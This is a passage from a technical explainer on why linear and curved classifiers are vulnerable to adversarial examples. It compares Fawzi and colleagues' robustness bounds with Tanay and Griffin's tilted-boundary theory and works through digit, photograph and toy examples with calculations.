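A higher limit for quadratic classifiers does not prove that a robust quadratic classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues kept the same theorems and experimental figures in the 2018 journal version, but added a warning that their result does not show that every linear classifier is less robust than every quadratic one.

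### Digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues tested these ideas on the two tasks they used to study random noise, telling fours from fives and aeroplanes from cars, again with every image scaled to length 1. The digit task had 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images, each shifted at random by up to three pixels in each direction. The photographs came from the CIFAR-10 collection, with 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

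The trained classifiers included a linear SVM, SVMs with quadratic and cubic boundaries, and two SVMs with radial basis function (RBF) kernels, which score an input by its closeness to training images. A narrower kernel lets the boundary bend more sharply.

They again compare robustness with κ, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other class. They call a classifier fragile when its average robustness is much smaller than κ.

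| Classifier | Test error, digits | Average robustness, digits | Test error, photographs | Average robustness, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |
| *Yardstick κ* | | *0.72* | | *0.39* |

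The linear classifier's robustness was a tenth of κ on the photographs, about the same fraction as on the digits. On the digits, every curved classifier was at least twice as robust as the linear one, and the narrow RBF kernel reached 44 percent of κ. On the photographs, none of them exceeded about 15 percent.

The robustness figures for the curved classifiers are less certain than those for the linear one. There is no simple formula for the distance to a curved boundary, so Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation. The search may find a larger one instead, so it can overstate a classifier's robustness but not understate it.

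### How much the bound explains

Fawzi and colleagues report distinguishability terms of 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs. With equally common classes, each term is already half the distance between the class averages, so it enters the bound unchanged. They conclude that the linear classifier's fragility is unsurprising because these terms are small, but they do not add the error term.

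The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses M = 1, equally common classes, and the linear SVM's training errors of 4.8 and 14.5 percent.

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance between class averages | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Error term, 2MR | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Bound without a bias | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Bound with a bias | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Measured average robustness | 0.08 | 0.04 |

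Even the smaller bound is three times the measured robustness for the digits and nearly nine times for the photographs. It is also higher for the photographs than for the digits, although the classifier was less robust on the photographs. Most of the bound for the photographs comes from the error term, which would be smaller than the distinguishability term only if the classifier's training error were below 3 percent.

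An appendix to the paper proposes a stricter test of fragility, based on the assumption that a change one tenth as long as κ never alters an image's true class. The thresholds are then 0.072 for the digits and 0.039 for the photographs. The bound cannot show that any linear classifier is fragile by this test on either task, because the distinguishability terms alone exceed the thresholds. The linear SVMs' measured average robustness, 0.08 for the digits and 0.04 for the photographs, is also just above the thresholds.

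The theorem's bound is probably loose, because misclassified images tend to lie close to the boundary. The paper does not report their distances, but if they were no farther from the boundary than the average image, the error term would shrink to about 0.01 on both tasks. The limits would then be 0.15 and 0.07, which are about twice the measured values and rank the two tasks correctly. The distance between averages may well explain much of the linear classifiers' fragility, but the theorem does not establish this for classifiers with ordinary error rates.

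The quadratic limits are even less informative. With R = 0, they are 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs, both well above κ. For every classifier that makes no training errors, κ is already a limit, because replacing a training image with its nearest neighbour from the other class always changes the label.

Fawzi and colleagues attribute the small distance between the class averages to variation within each class. An object can appear in many positions and shapes, and averaging over them blurs what distinguishes it, much as averaging over positions erased the lines. The random shifts in their digit experiment probably had the same effect. In the journal version, they also note that engineers usually apply linear classifiers to features computed from the image, such as the outputs of a network's early layers, rather than to raw pixels. The bound applies to those features too, but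 a small change in the features need not correspond to a small change in the image.

### Is low flexibility the cause?

In *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, a short workshop version of the work, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) attribute adversarial vulnerability to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. They add that their results "go in the same direction" as the linear explanation of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The longer versions attribute vulnerability to the same cause but omit that remark.

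According to Fawzi and colleagues, a linear classifier can probably be both accurate and robust when the class averages are far apart, whatever the dimension. If many small changes adding up were enough to make a linear classifier vulnerable, high dimension would instead be a problem on every task.

The digit experiment fits their diagnosis, but it does not isolate the effect of flexibility because the curved classifiers were also much more accurate, with test errors of about 1 percent or less against 7 percent for the linear one. The results on photographs fit less well. There the quadratic SVM was slightly less robust than the linear one, and the narrow RBF kernel was still fragile even though it was flexible enough to label every training image correctly. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that robustness on such tasks needs either a more flexible family of classifiers or a better way of training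 the existing ones, and the second possibility would mean that low flexibility is not the whole cause.

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a problem where linear classifiers can be accurate but are provably not robust. Each of n coordinates equals the true class, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. A linear classifier that adds up the coordinates is almost always right when n is large. But an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to ½ can make any linear classifier wrong on a substantial fraction of inputs. A slightly more complex classifier resists this attack by rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up, which restores the original values.

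With 10,000 coordinates, for example, the coordinates typically add up to about 200 in the direction of the true class, and the sum gives the right answer 97.7 percent of the time. The adversary can shift this sum by 5,000, but rounding the coordinates before adding them keeps the accuracy under attack at 97.7 percent. The class averages differ by only 0.04 in each coordinate, which limits the robustness of a linear classifier. Rounding instead relies on the larger differences between individual inputs from opposite classes, which typically differ by 2 in about half of their coordinates.

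Tasks can differ greatly in how flexible a classifier they need. In another of Nakkiran's constructions, one coordinate carries a faint signal of the class, and the others encode the class through a function that is hard to compute. A linear classifier that uses this signal makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but a small perturbation can erase the signal. Any robust classifier therefore has to compute the hard function, which takes time exponential in the number of coordinates.

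In common image collections, images of different classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L-infinity distance between any two training images with different labels. It was 0.737 in MNIST and 0.212 in CIFAR-10, about seven times the perturbation sizes researchers typically test (0.1 and 0.031, respectively). They also prove that if all inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly and withstands any change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member.

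This result depends on the same kind of distance as κ, but uses the minimum rather than an average. It does not depend on the distance between class averages. However, Yang and colleagues' classifier requires knowledge of every input that could occur, so the proof does not show how to learn it from a limited training set.

A flexible classifier can still be vulnerable if training doesn't make use of its flexibility. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data with k clusters of inputs, divided about equally between two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, and each has length √d, where d is the dimension. A network with one hidden layer can withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d if each hidden unit detects a single cluster. But the researchers prove that gradient descent makes each unit respond to an average of the cluster centres,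 and that perturbations of length proportional to √(d/k) can then make the network misclassify inputs.

The linear limit on these data has the same scale. If each class has k/2 clusters, the class averages are 2√(d/k) apart, so a linear classifier with almost no errors has an average robustness of at most about √(d/k). The network is flexible enough to be far more robust, but ordinary training leaves it about as fragile as a good linear classifier. When Li and colleagues trained the network to identify the individual clusters instead of the two classes, its robustness was proportional to √d.

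On some tasks, no amount of flexibility in the classifier helps. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem with one strong feature and many weak ones, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves limits on the robustness of any classifier when a smooth function generates the data from many random inputs.

Low flexibility is therefore one of several sufficient causes of fragility. It makes an accurate classifier fragile when the class averages are close together but individual inputs of different classes are far apart. In that case, linearity causes the fragility because a linear classifier can use only the difference between the averages, not because it adds up many small changes.

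### Distant averages do not guarantee robustness

The bound is an upper limit, and a classifier's average robustness can be far below it. Even a classifier that reaches the bound can be fragile on many inputs, because the bound concerns an average. Suppose each input is a single number, and class +1 contains 0.01 and 10 while class −1 contains −0.01 and −10. The class averages are about 10 apart. A classifier that uses the number's sign makes no errors and has an average robustness of about 5, which equals the bound, but a change of just over 0.01 is enough to flip half of its decisions.

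A low upper bound on average robustness limits how many inputs can be far from the boundary. For example, an error-free linear classifier on the digits has an average robustness of at most 0.14, so no more than half the images can be farther than 0.28 from its boundary.

A classifier can also be less robust than the distance between class averages allows because its weights point in the wrong direction. Suppose class +1 consists of the input (5, 0.1) and class −1 of (−5, −0.1). The nearest-centroid classifier has a robustness of 5. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate also classifies both inputs correctly, but has a robustness of 0.1.

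The deviation angle is the angle between a linear classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. The proof of the bound shows that when a linear classifier makes no errors and the classes are equally common, its average robustness equals half the distance between the class averages multiplied by the cosine of this angle. Misclassified inputs can only raise average robustness above this product. The linear SVM for fours and fives had an average robustness of 0.08, while the distance between the class averages allowed up to 0.14, so its deviation angle must have been at least about 50 degrees.

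## How a tilted boundary makes a linear classifier vulnerable

Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to weights that point in the wrong direction, which can bring the boundary close to the inputs even when the class averages are far apart. They begin with the problem mentioned earlier, on which a linear SVM has no adversarial examples.

### Images that are half noise

The problem has two classes of 100 × 100 images. The left half of every image is noise, with each pixel's brightness chosen at random between 0 and 1. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it made no errors on the training images or new ones. Its weights were close to 0 for the pixels on the left and close to 1 for those on the right.

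For an image with a black right half, the smallest change that flips the decision lightens all the pixels on the right together. At the boundary the right half is mid-grey, and a person would also place the image between the two classes. Lightening the pixels by the same amount again turns the right half white, and the image becomes an ordinary member of the other class.

Many tiny changes add up here too, but not by enough to change the classification. With a weight of 1 on each of 5,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 1/255 shifts the score by about 20. By the same arithmetic, which is not in the paper, every image's score is 2,500 away from zero, so an adversary has to change the pixels by 0.5.

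Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is very artificial, but they conclude from it that the linear explanation cannot be used to predict which classes of images will be affected by adversarial examples.

### Mirror images

To say what makes this problem special, Tanay and Griffin rescale the weight vector to length 1. Call the rescaled vector c and the rescaled bias c₀. The score d(x) = c·x + c₀ is then the signed distance from the image x to the boundary. Moving x by that distance toward the boundary gives the nearest image on it, and moving twice as far gives the *mirror image*,

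m(x) = x − 2d(x)c.

The mirror image is the nearest image with exactly the opposite score, so the classifier assigns it to the other class as confidently as it classified the original.

Tanay and Griffin define a classifier as having no adversarial examples if the mirror images of each class are exactly the members of the other class. The half-noise images meet this condition because mirroring swaps black and white on the right and leaves the noise unchanged. Tanay and Griffin expect classes of real images to meet it rarely.

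Only the nearest-centroid classifier can satisfy the condition. Mirroring every image in a class across the boundary also mirrors the class average, so the mirrored average must coincide with the average of the other class. This happens only if the boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between the two averages, which is the nearest-centroid classifier's boundary.

The condition does not depend on the size of the change. Suppose the right halves were greys with brightnesses of 0.50 and 0.51. The classes would still be mirror images, so the classifier would still have no adversarial examples by this definition, even though a change of 0.005 per pixel would flip any decision.

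### From mirror images to an angle

Because almost every real classifier fails the strict condition, Tanay and Griffin also define a graded measure, the *adversarial strength*. It depends only on the class averages m₊ and m₋. If m₊′ is the mirror image of m₊, the strength for class +1 is

arctan(‖m₋ − m₊′‖₂ / ‖m₊ − m₊′‖₂).

The numerator is the distance from the mirror image of m₊ to m₋, the average of the other class. The denominator is the distance from m₊ to its mirror image. The strength is 0° when the mirror image lands exactly on m₋. It approaches 90° as the boundary gets very close to m₊, because mirroring then hardly moves m₊.

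When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, the strength equals the deviation angle δ. To see why, let D be the distance between the averages. The average m₊ lies D/2 from the midpoint, so its distance from the boundary is (D/2) cos δ. Mirroring moves m₊ twice that distance, D cos δ, along a line that makes an angle δ with the segment from m₊ to m₋.

The points m₊, m₊′ and m₋ therefore form a triangle in which sides of length D cos δ and D meet at an angle δ. By the law of cosines, the square of the third side is

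D² cos² δ + D² − 2D² cos² δ = D² sin² δ.

The strength is the arctangent of D sin δ divided by D cos δ, which is δ.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* illustrates this with images that vary along a single line in a two-dimensional space. If one class sits at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), tilting a boundary that passes through the origin has the following effect:

| Deviation angle | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Mirror image of (1, 0) |
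|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| 45° | 0.71 | (0, −1) |
| 80° | 0.17 | (0.94, −0.34) |
| 89° | 0.02 | (1.00, −0.03) |

All four boundaries classify both points correctly. At 0°, mirroring a point across the boundary turns it from one class into the other. At 89°, mirroring moves the point only slightly, almost entirely along the second coordinate, and barely changes the first, which is the only one that distinguishes the classes.

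If the boundary doesn't pass through the midpoint, the two classes have different strengths. A boundary with no tilt that runs through m₊ has a strength of 90° for class +1 and 27° for class −1. (Tanay and Griffin's general formula swaps the two classes, which makes no difference at the midpoint.)

### Tilting the boundary

An accurate classifier can be strongly tilted because data usually vary much less in some directions than in others. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are almost always black. The boundary must separate the classes correctly where there are data, but elsewhere it can run in any direction, including close alongside the data. Tanay and Griffin use this to explain how an image can be close to the boundary, without assuming that there are pockets of misclassified images.

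They tilt the boundary toward a direction z, a vector of length 1 along which the data hardly vary. They write the weight vector as

c = cos θ · u + sin θ · z,

where u also has length 1 and is at right angles to z. Tilting means increasing the angle θ while u stays the same. The score of an input x is

cos θ · (u·x + k) + sin θ · (z·x),

where the constant k stays fixed so that the boundary pivots instead of sliding away.

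Suppose first that the data do not vary along z, so z·x is zero for every input. Tilting the boundary to any angle below 90° then multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no decision changes, but the boundary gets closer to every input. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° reduces every distance to cos 81°/cos 9°, or about 16 percent, of its value at 9°.

If the data vary slightly along z, some decisions do change. Tanay and Griffin calculate the share that changes for data that follow independent bell curves centred on the boundary, with variance v_u along u and v_z along z. When the variances are equal, the data form a round cloud. Two boundaries through its centre then give different classifications only in two opposite wedges, which contain a share of the data equal to the angle between the boundaries, in radians, divided by π.

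When the variances are unequal, one can stretch the z axis until the cloud is round. No input changes sides, but a tilt of θ becomes the angle whose tangent is √(v_z/v_u) tan θ. The share of decisions that change between tilts θ₁ and θ₂ is therefore

(1/π) [arctan(√(v_z/v_u) tan θ₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v_u) tan θ₁)].

In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variances v_u and v_z are 1 and 10⁻⁶, so the data spread a thousand times less along z than along u. The tangents of 9° and 81° are 0.158 and 6.31. Stretching divides these tangents by a thousand, which leaves tilts of 0.00016 and 0.0063 radians. The difference between the two tilts, divided by π, is 0.002, so only 0.2 percent of decisions change.

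The same formula shows how far this can go. The first share in the following table is Tanay and Griffin's, and the other figures extend their example:

| Tilt from 9° to | Decisions changed | Average distance from the boundary, as a share of that at 9° |
|---|---|---|
| 81° | 0.2% | 16% |
| 89.1° | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 89.91° | 18% | 0.2% |

The error rate can't rise by more than the share of decisions that change. Two well-separated classes would usually have fewer inputs near the boundary than a single bell curve does, so accuracy would fall even less.

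But the spread of the data along z limits the tilt. Tanay and Griffin point out that an accurate classifier's boundary must normally be more than one standard deviation from each class average, measured along the weight vector. So the boundary can be extremely close to the data only in a direction where the data vary extremely little.

Tilting increases the deviation angle when z is perpendicular to the difference between the class averages. In that case cos δ = cos θ cos φ, where φ is the angle between u and the nearest-centroid weight vector, so δ approaches 90° as θ does. Tanay and Griffin conclude that if the data have directions of low enough variance, every linear classifier has a tilted counterpart with the same or almost the same performance and arbitrarily strong adversarial examples.

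Later theorems support the link between low variance and vulnerability. For Gaussian data, Vilucchio and colleagues prove that attacks become possible on more inputs as the variance along the weight vector shrinks, other things being equal, though they measure tilt from the true labelling rule instead of the nearest-centroid classifier. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that standard gradient methods leave small neural networks trained on data in a flat subspace vulnerable to small changes perpendicular to it.

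### Three types of adversarial example

A tilted boundary is sometimes the price of accuracy and sometimes a pure loss. Tanay and Griffin separate these cases by comparing deviation angles with error rates. They set aside every linear classifier that makes more errors than the nearest-centroid classifier. Among those with the lowest error that a linear classifier can achieve, they call the one with the smallest deviation angle the *label boundary*. They then sort adversarial examples by the classifier that has them:

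- Type 0 adversarial examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- Type 1 adversarial examples affect classifiers tilted no further than the label boundary. Here a gain in accuracy can make up for the tilt.
- Type 2 adversarial examples affect classifiers tilted further than the label boundary. The extra tilt gains nothing, since the label boundary makes no more errors and has weaker adversarial examples.

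Tanay and Griffin attribute types 0 and 1 to the limited expressiveness of linear models, and type 2 to overfitting. Their explanation of types 0 and 1 is similar to that of Fawzi and colleagues, who attribute vulnerability to low flexibility. Tanay and Griffin expect the perturbation to look like a feature that a linear classifier can use in types 0 and 1, and like noise in type 2.

The logistic regression model that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained on 3s and 7s probably belongs with types 0 and 1. They thought its weights were not recognisably related to the difference between the digits. Tanay and Griffin reply that the weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier.

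To produce type 2 examples, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 percent of the half-noise images with entirely random ones. No classifier can do better than guess on these, so the lowest possible expected error is 2.5 percent. The nearest-centroid classifier achieves this, so tilting the boundary cannot improve on it. An SVM that tolerated some training errors had a deviation angle of only 3° and a training error of 2.2 percent. An SVM that had to classify every training image correctly did so, but its deviation angle was 87°, and barely visible, noise-like changes were enough to flip its decisions.

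A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that this tilt barely reduces accuracy on new images. The uncorrupted classes are 71 apart, so a boundary tilted by 87° through their midpoint is about 1.7 from each class average. The noise in a new image moves its score by a standard deviation of at most 0.29, about one sixth of that distance. The tilted classifier should therefore get nearly all the uncorrupted images right and, like any other classifier, half of the random ones, so its accuracy on a test set would not reveal the tilt.

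*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) similarly distinguishes attack directions that a linear classifier can defend against without losing accuracy from those where defending reduces accuracy.

### When a larger tilt helps

Deviation angle alone is not enough to sort classifiers, because a boundary that tilts too little can also be too close to the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak varies much less but separates the two groups completely. A classifier has to tilt toward this low-variance feature to make no errors.

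Haldar and colleagues prove that logistic regression trained by gradient descent learns low-variance features slowly. The steps must be small enough for the high-variance directions, where the training loss curves most sharply, and steps that small make little progress in the low-variance directions. If training stops early, the boundary may separate the training data but still pass very close to some of the points.

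This conflicts with the three types, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the wing feature is spread evenly from −1 to 9 for birds and from −9 to 1 for insects, while the beak feature is 0.5 for every bird and −0.5 for every insect. The two groups are equally common, and all three classifiers below have zero bias.

| Weights (wing, beak) | Deviation angle | Clean error | Average robustness | Robust error at ε = 0.3 | Robust error at ε = 0.6 |
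|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5), nearest-centroid | 0° | 9.4% | 4.1 | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| (1, 2), label boundary | 56° | 0% | 2.2 | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| (0, 1), largest margin | 83° | 0% | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

By Tanay and Griffin's definition, the classifier with the largest margin has type 2 adversarial examples, because the label boundary also makes no errors and is less tilted. Yet at ε = 0.3, an adversary can fool the other two classifiers but not the one with the largest margin. At ε = 0.6, an adversary can fool that classifier on every input. The deviation angle therefore indicates only average robustness.

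### Joining the two theories

The proof of Fawzi and colleagues' bound already joins the deviation angle to the distance between class averages for classifiers that make no errors. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* derives the same product in a form that allows for errors and any bias. When the classes are equally common, the average signed distance to the boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as negative, is

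½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ cos δ.

A misclassified input at distance t counts as −t in this average but as +t in average robustness. Adding the difference of 2t for each such input gives an exact formula:

average robustness = ½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ cos δ + 2e.

Here e is the average distance by which inputs lie on the wrong side of the boundary, with correctly classified inputs counted as zero. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* calls this quantity the error distance. The formula with the 2e term is derived here from the definitions in both papers.

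This holds for the four two-pixel images from earlier, where half the distance between the class averages is 1.46. The SVM makes no errors and has a deviation angle of 31°, so its average robustness is 1.46 × cos 31° = 1.25. The nearest-centroid classifier has no tilt, but one of the four images lies on the wrong side of its boundary, at a distance of 0.34. That makes e about 0.086 and the average robustness 1.46 + 0.17 = 1.63.

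The formula also refines the estimate of the tilt for the linear SVM on fours and fives. Without the error term, cos δ is 0.08/0.14, or 0.57, and the tilt is about 55°. Because the two published figures are rounded, the tilt could be anywhere from about 51° to 59°.

The error term makes the true angle larger. If the misclassified training images were as far from the boundary as the average image, 2e would be about 0.008 and the tilt about 59°. The same assumption raises the estimate from 48° to 62° for aeroplanes and cars, where the SVM's training error was three times as high, so the tilt on that task is much less certain.

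A tilt of 55° reduces the robustness that the class averages allow by only 43 percent. Because the cosine falls slowly at first, a tilt of 30° removes just 13 percent, while a tilt of 60° removes half and one of 89° removes 98 percent.

On the digits, the closeness of the two class averages probably reduces robustness more than the tilt does. It limits a linear classifier's robustness to 0.14, about a fifth of the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of the other class (0.72), whereas removing the tilt would raise robustness by a factor of less than two. However, none of the trained classifiers came near 0.72. The most robust curved classifier achieved 0.32, which is 2.3 times the linear limit, and by this comparison the difference between the two effects is much smaller.

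### Either condition can act alone

The images of vertical and horizontal lines show that a classifier can be fragile without any tilt. The classifier that adds up all the pixels gives every pixel the same weight, and the class averages differ by the same amount, 2a, at every pixel. The deviation angle and the adversarial strength are therefore both zero.

With a = 0.02, the mirror image of a vertical line is the same line with every pixel darker by 0.04. It is still clearly vertical, but the classifier labels it horizontal. This is a type 0 adversarial example, and it has the lowest possible strength on Tanay and Griffin's scale even though the change is small.

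The SVM that fitted every random image in the half-noise problem shows the reverse. Replacing 5 percent of the images with random ones brings the class averages only slightly closer together, from 71 apart to 67. Since the SVM made no training errors, its average robustness on the training images is half of 67 multiplied by the cosine of 87.3°, or about 1.6. To compare problems with different numbers of pixels, the last column below converts average robustness to a root-mean-square change per pixel:

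| Classifier | Half the distance between averages | Deviation angle | Average robustness | Change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images | 35.4 | 0° | 35.4 | 0.35 |
| Line images with 25 pixels | 0.1 | 0° | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Half-noise images, 5% random, no training errors | 33.6 | 87° | 1.6 | 0.016 |

The last two classifiers are about equally fragile per pixel, one because the averages nearly coincide and the other because the boundary is tilted.

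The deviation angle does not distinguish the first two rows because it measures a classifier only relative to the nearest-centroid classifier on the same data, whose own robustness may be high or low. Halving a in the line images would halve the distance to the boundary but leave the angle at zero. Removing the tilt would make the third classifier about 20 times as robust. The classifier for line images has no tilt, so it cannot be made more robust this way.

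## When a flipped label counts as an error

The classifier that adds up all the pixels can label a vertical line horizontal if we darken the line slightly. Most people would call this an error, but if brightness defined the two classes, the new label would be correct. Whether a linear classifier is vulnerable therefore depends partly on what counts as an adversarial example.

### Size, label and score

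*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions of a successful attack that researchers often treat as one. Under the first, an attack succeeds if the prediction changes; under the second, if the new prediction differs from the original input's true label; and under the third, if it differs from the perturbed input's true label. All three agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Average robustness uses the first definition, and robust error uses the second. The third is the most natural, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that it is usually impossible to apply because nobody has labelled the perturbed inputs.

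When a perturbed image has no true label, researchers need another way to decide whether a flipped label is an error. The simplest is to require that the perturbation be small compared with the distance between the classes. Fawzi and colleagues measure that distance as the average distance from an image to the nearest image in the other class, while Tanay and Griffin use the distance between the class averages.

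A label test checks whether the perturbed input still belongs to its original class. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) uses a reference classifier, such as human vision, to decide this. A perturbation is adversarial only if the classifier and the reference agree on the original input and the perturbation changes the classifier's label but not the reference's.

Vilucchio and colleagues use a stricter test. They assume that the true labels come from a numerical score, and they call an attack consistent if it flips the classifier's decision without changing that score.

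The four-pixel line images show how much the choice matters. With a brightness offset of 0.05, darkening each pixel of a vertical line by 0.05 brings it to the boundary of the classifier that adds up the pixels. The change has an L2 size of 0.1. Each test can give either verdict on it:

| Test | Standard of comparison | Effect of the darkening | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Distance between class averages, 0.2 | Half that distance | No |
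| Size | Distance to nearest image of other class, 1.43 | One fourteenth of that distance | Yes |
| Label | Direction of the line | Still vertical | Yes |
| Label | Total brightness | Reaches the edge of the other class | No |
| Score | (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) | Stays at 1 | Yes |
| Score | Total brightness minus 2 | Falls from 0.2 to 0 | No |

Line direction and total brightness each give the right label for all four original images, so the data alone do not determine which is the true rule.

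Whether a classifier is vulnerable at all can depend on the choice of reference. Suggala and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness do not conflict if the reference is the most accurate classifier possible. That classifier has no adversarial examples by definition, because its predictions always match the reference. For example, the nearest-centroid classifier is the most accurate one on the earlier Gaussian data with a thin signal. It is almost always wrong under attack, but none of those errors count under the label test when the same classifier is the reference.

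Treating the flipped label as correct is reasonable if the perturbed inputs have become typical of the other class, as they have in the Gaussian data. It is much less reasonable for the lines, where the most accurate linear rule differs from the one a person would use.

### Are the perturbed 3s and 7s still 3s and 7s?

The best-known disagreement about these tests is over the attack on the logistic regression model for 3s and 7s, which shifted every pixel by 0.25. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy saw no recognisable link between the perturbation and the digits, while Tanay and Griffin saw in it the average 3 minus the average 7. Tanay and Griffin also contrast this visible change with the perturbation that got the panda classified as a gibbon, which looked like noise and changed each pixel by only 0.007, about 1/36 as much.

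The two sides were partly looking at different pictures. Tanay and Griffin looked at the weights themselves, which give the direction of the best L2 attack. The other side looked at the worst L-infinity perturbation, which uses only the signs of the weights, so a pixel at the edge of the image with a weight of almost zero changes as much as a pixel in the middle of the digit. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) traces the noisy border in the published perturbation to these near-zero weights. A perturbation can therefore look unrelated to the digits even when the classifier relies on a sensible difference between them.

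Galloway and colleagues also repeated the experiment using the average 3 minus the average 7 as the starting weights, then training with weight decay. The same attack then caused 59 percent error instead of 99 percent, while the error on clean digits rose from 1.6 to 4 percent. When they attacked along the weights instead of the signs of the weights, the average 3 was visible in altered 7s, and the average 7 in altered 3s. They judged these images ambiguous even to people, although the classifier still correctly labelled the ones shown in the paper.

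Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had considered such digits readable, but neither group reports asking a panel of people to label the images.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked people to label images with a different kind of perturbation, one meant to change the digit people saw. They altered 100 MNIST digits, using nearby images of other digits as a guide. They counted an alteration as successful if more than 70 percent of the labellers agreed on the same new digit.

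| Largest change to any pixel | Automated alterations that succeeded | Handmade alterations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A well-chosen change of 0.3 can thus turn one digit into another, even though Yang and colleagues found a gap of 0.737 between the classes in MNIST. Both can be true because the altered digits are not in the dataset. A wide gap between the classes in a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that every smaller change preserves the true label.

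Ignoring changes to the correct label can make a classifier look better than it is. A proof showed that one neural network would keep its correct label for 87 percent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. But its label matched people's on only 12 percent of handmade alterations of that size, because it kept giving the old label after the digit had changed.

A better measure of distance would not easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a measure, anyone could label every image correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

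None of this shows that the attacked 3s and 7s changed class. Tramèr and colleagues chose their alterations to mislead people, whereas the attack on the logistic regression model was meant to mislead the model. The attacked digits are probably still adversarial by the label test, because most people can read them. But the attack is a poor example of a change unrelated to the classes, because the classifier's weights reflect a real difference between a 3 and a 7.

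### Photographs with invisible changes

Linear classifiers can also fail after changes that nobody would notice. In *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, Andrej Karpathy (2015) trained one on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. He shrank each photograph to 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, and the classifier learned a separate weight vector for each class. To make it label a photograph of something else as a goldfish, he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the image.

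Strong regularisation, a hefty penalty on large weights, produced smooth weights that looked like blurred pictures, and fooling the classifier then took a noticeable change. With a very weak penalty, the altered photographs were almost indistinguishable from the originals, yet the classifier assigned them to the wrong class with 100 percent confidence.

The accuracies fit Tanay and Griffin's distinction between a tilt that improves accuracy and a tilt that only overfits. The smooth classifier labelled 1.6 percent of photographs correctly, while the most accurate one, which had noisier weights, labelled 3.0 percent correctly. The classifier with the very weak penalty was easier to fool and slightly less accurate, at 2.8 percent. Karpathy judged the changes by eye and did not report their sizes, so the comparison is only qualitative.

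He suggests that stronger regularisation helps because smaller weights make the score less sensitive. That can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling the weights and biases does not move any boundary. The direction of the weights must also have changed, as their smoother appearance indicates.

A classifier with 3 percent accuracy does 30 times better than guessing among 1,000 classes, but it gets 97 percent of photographs wrong before anyone attacks it. If any changed prediction counts as an error, an adversary might succeed on every photograph. Under the label test of Suggala and colleagues, at most 3 percent of photographs can have an adversarial example, because the classifier must label the original photograph correctly. Karpathy's experiment is good evidence that invisible changes can control a linear classifier's output on natural images, but weak evidence about accurate linear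 classifiers, which may not exist for raw photographs of this kind.

### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Vilucchio and colleagues assume that the true rule is known, so they don't need human judgement. In their basic model, the true label depends on a score w⋆·x, and the classifier uses a score w·x with no bias. A perturbation r leaves the true score unchanged exactly when w⋆·r = 0, that is, when r is perpendicular to the true weights w⋆.

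This restriction makes part of the classifier's weight vector useless to the adversary. We can split w into a part parallel to w⋆ and a part perpendicular to it, w⊥. The parallel part contributes nothing to w·r, so a perturbation of L2 size ε can move the classifier's score by at most ε‖w⊥‖₂. It does so when r points along w⊥. A consistent L2 attack on x therefore exists exactly when

ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|.

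For other measures of size, the left side becomes ε times the smallest dual norm of w − νw⋆ over all numbers ν.

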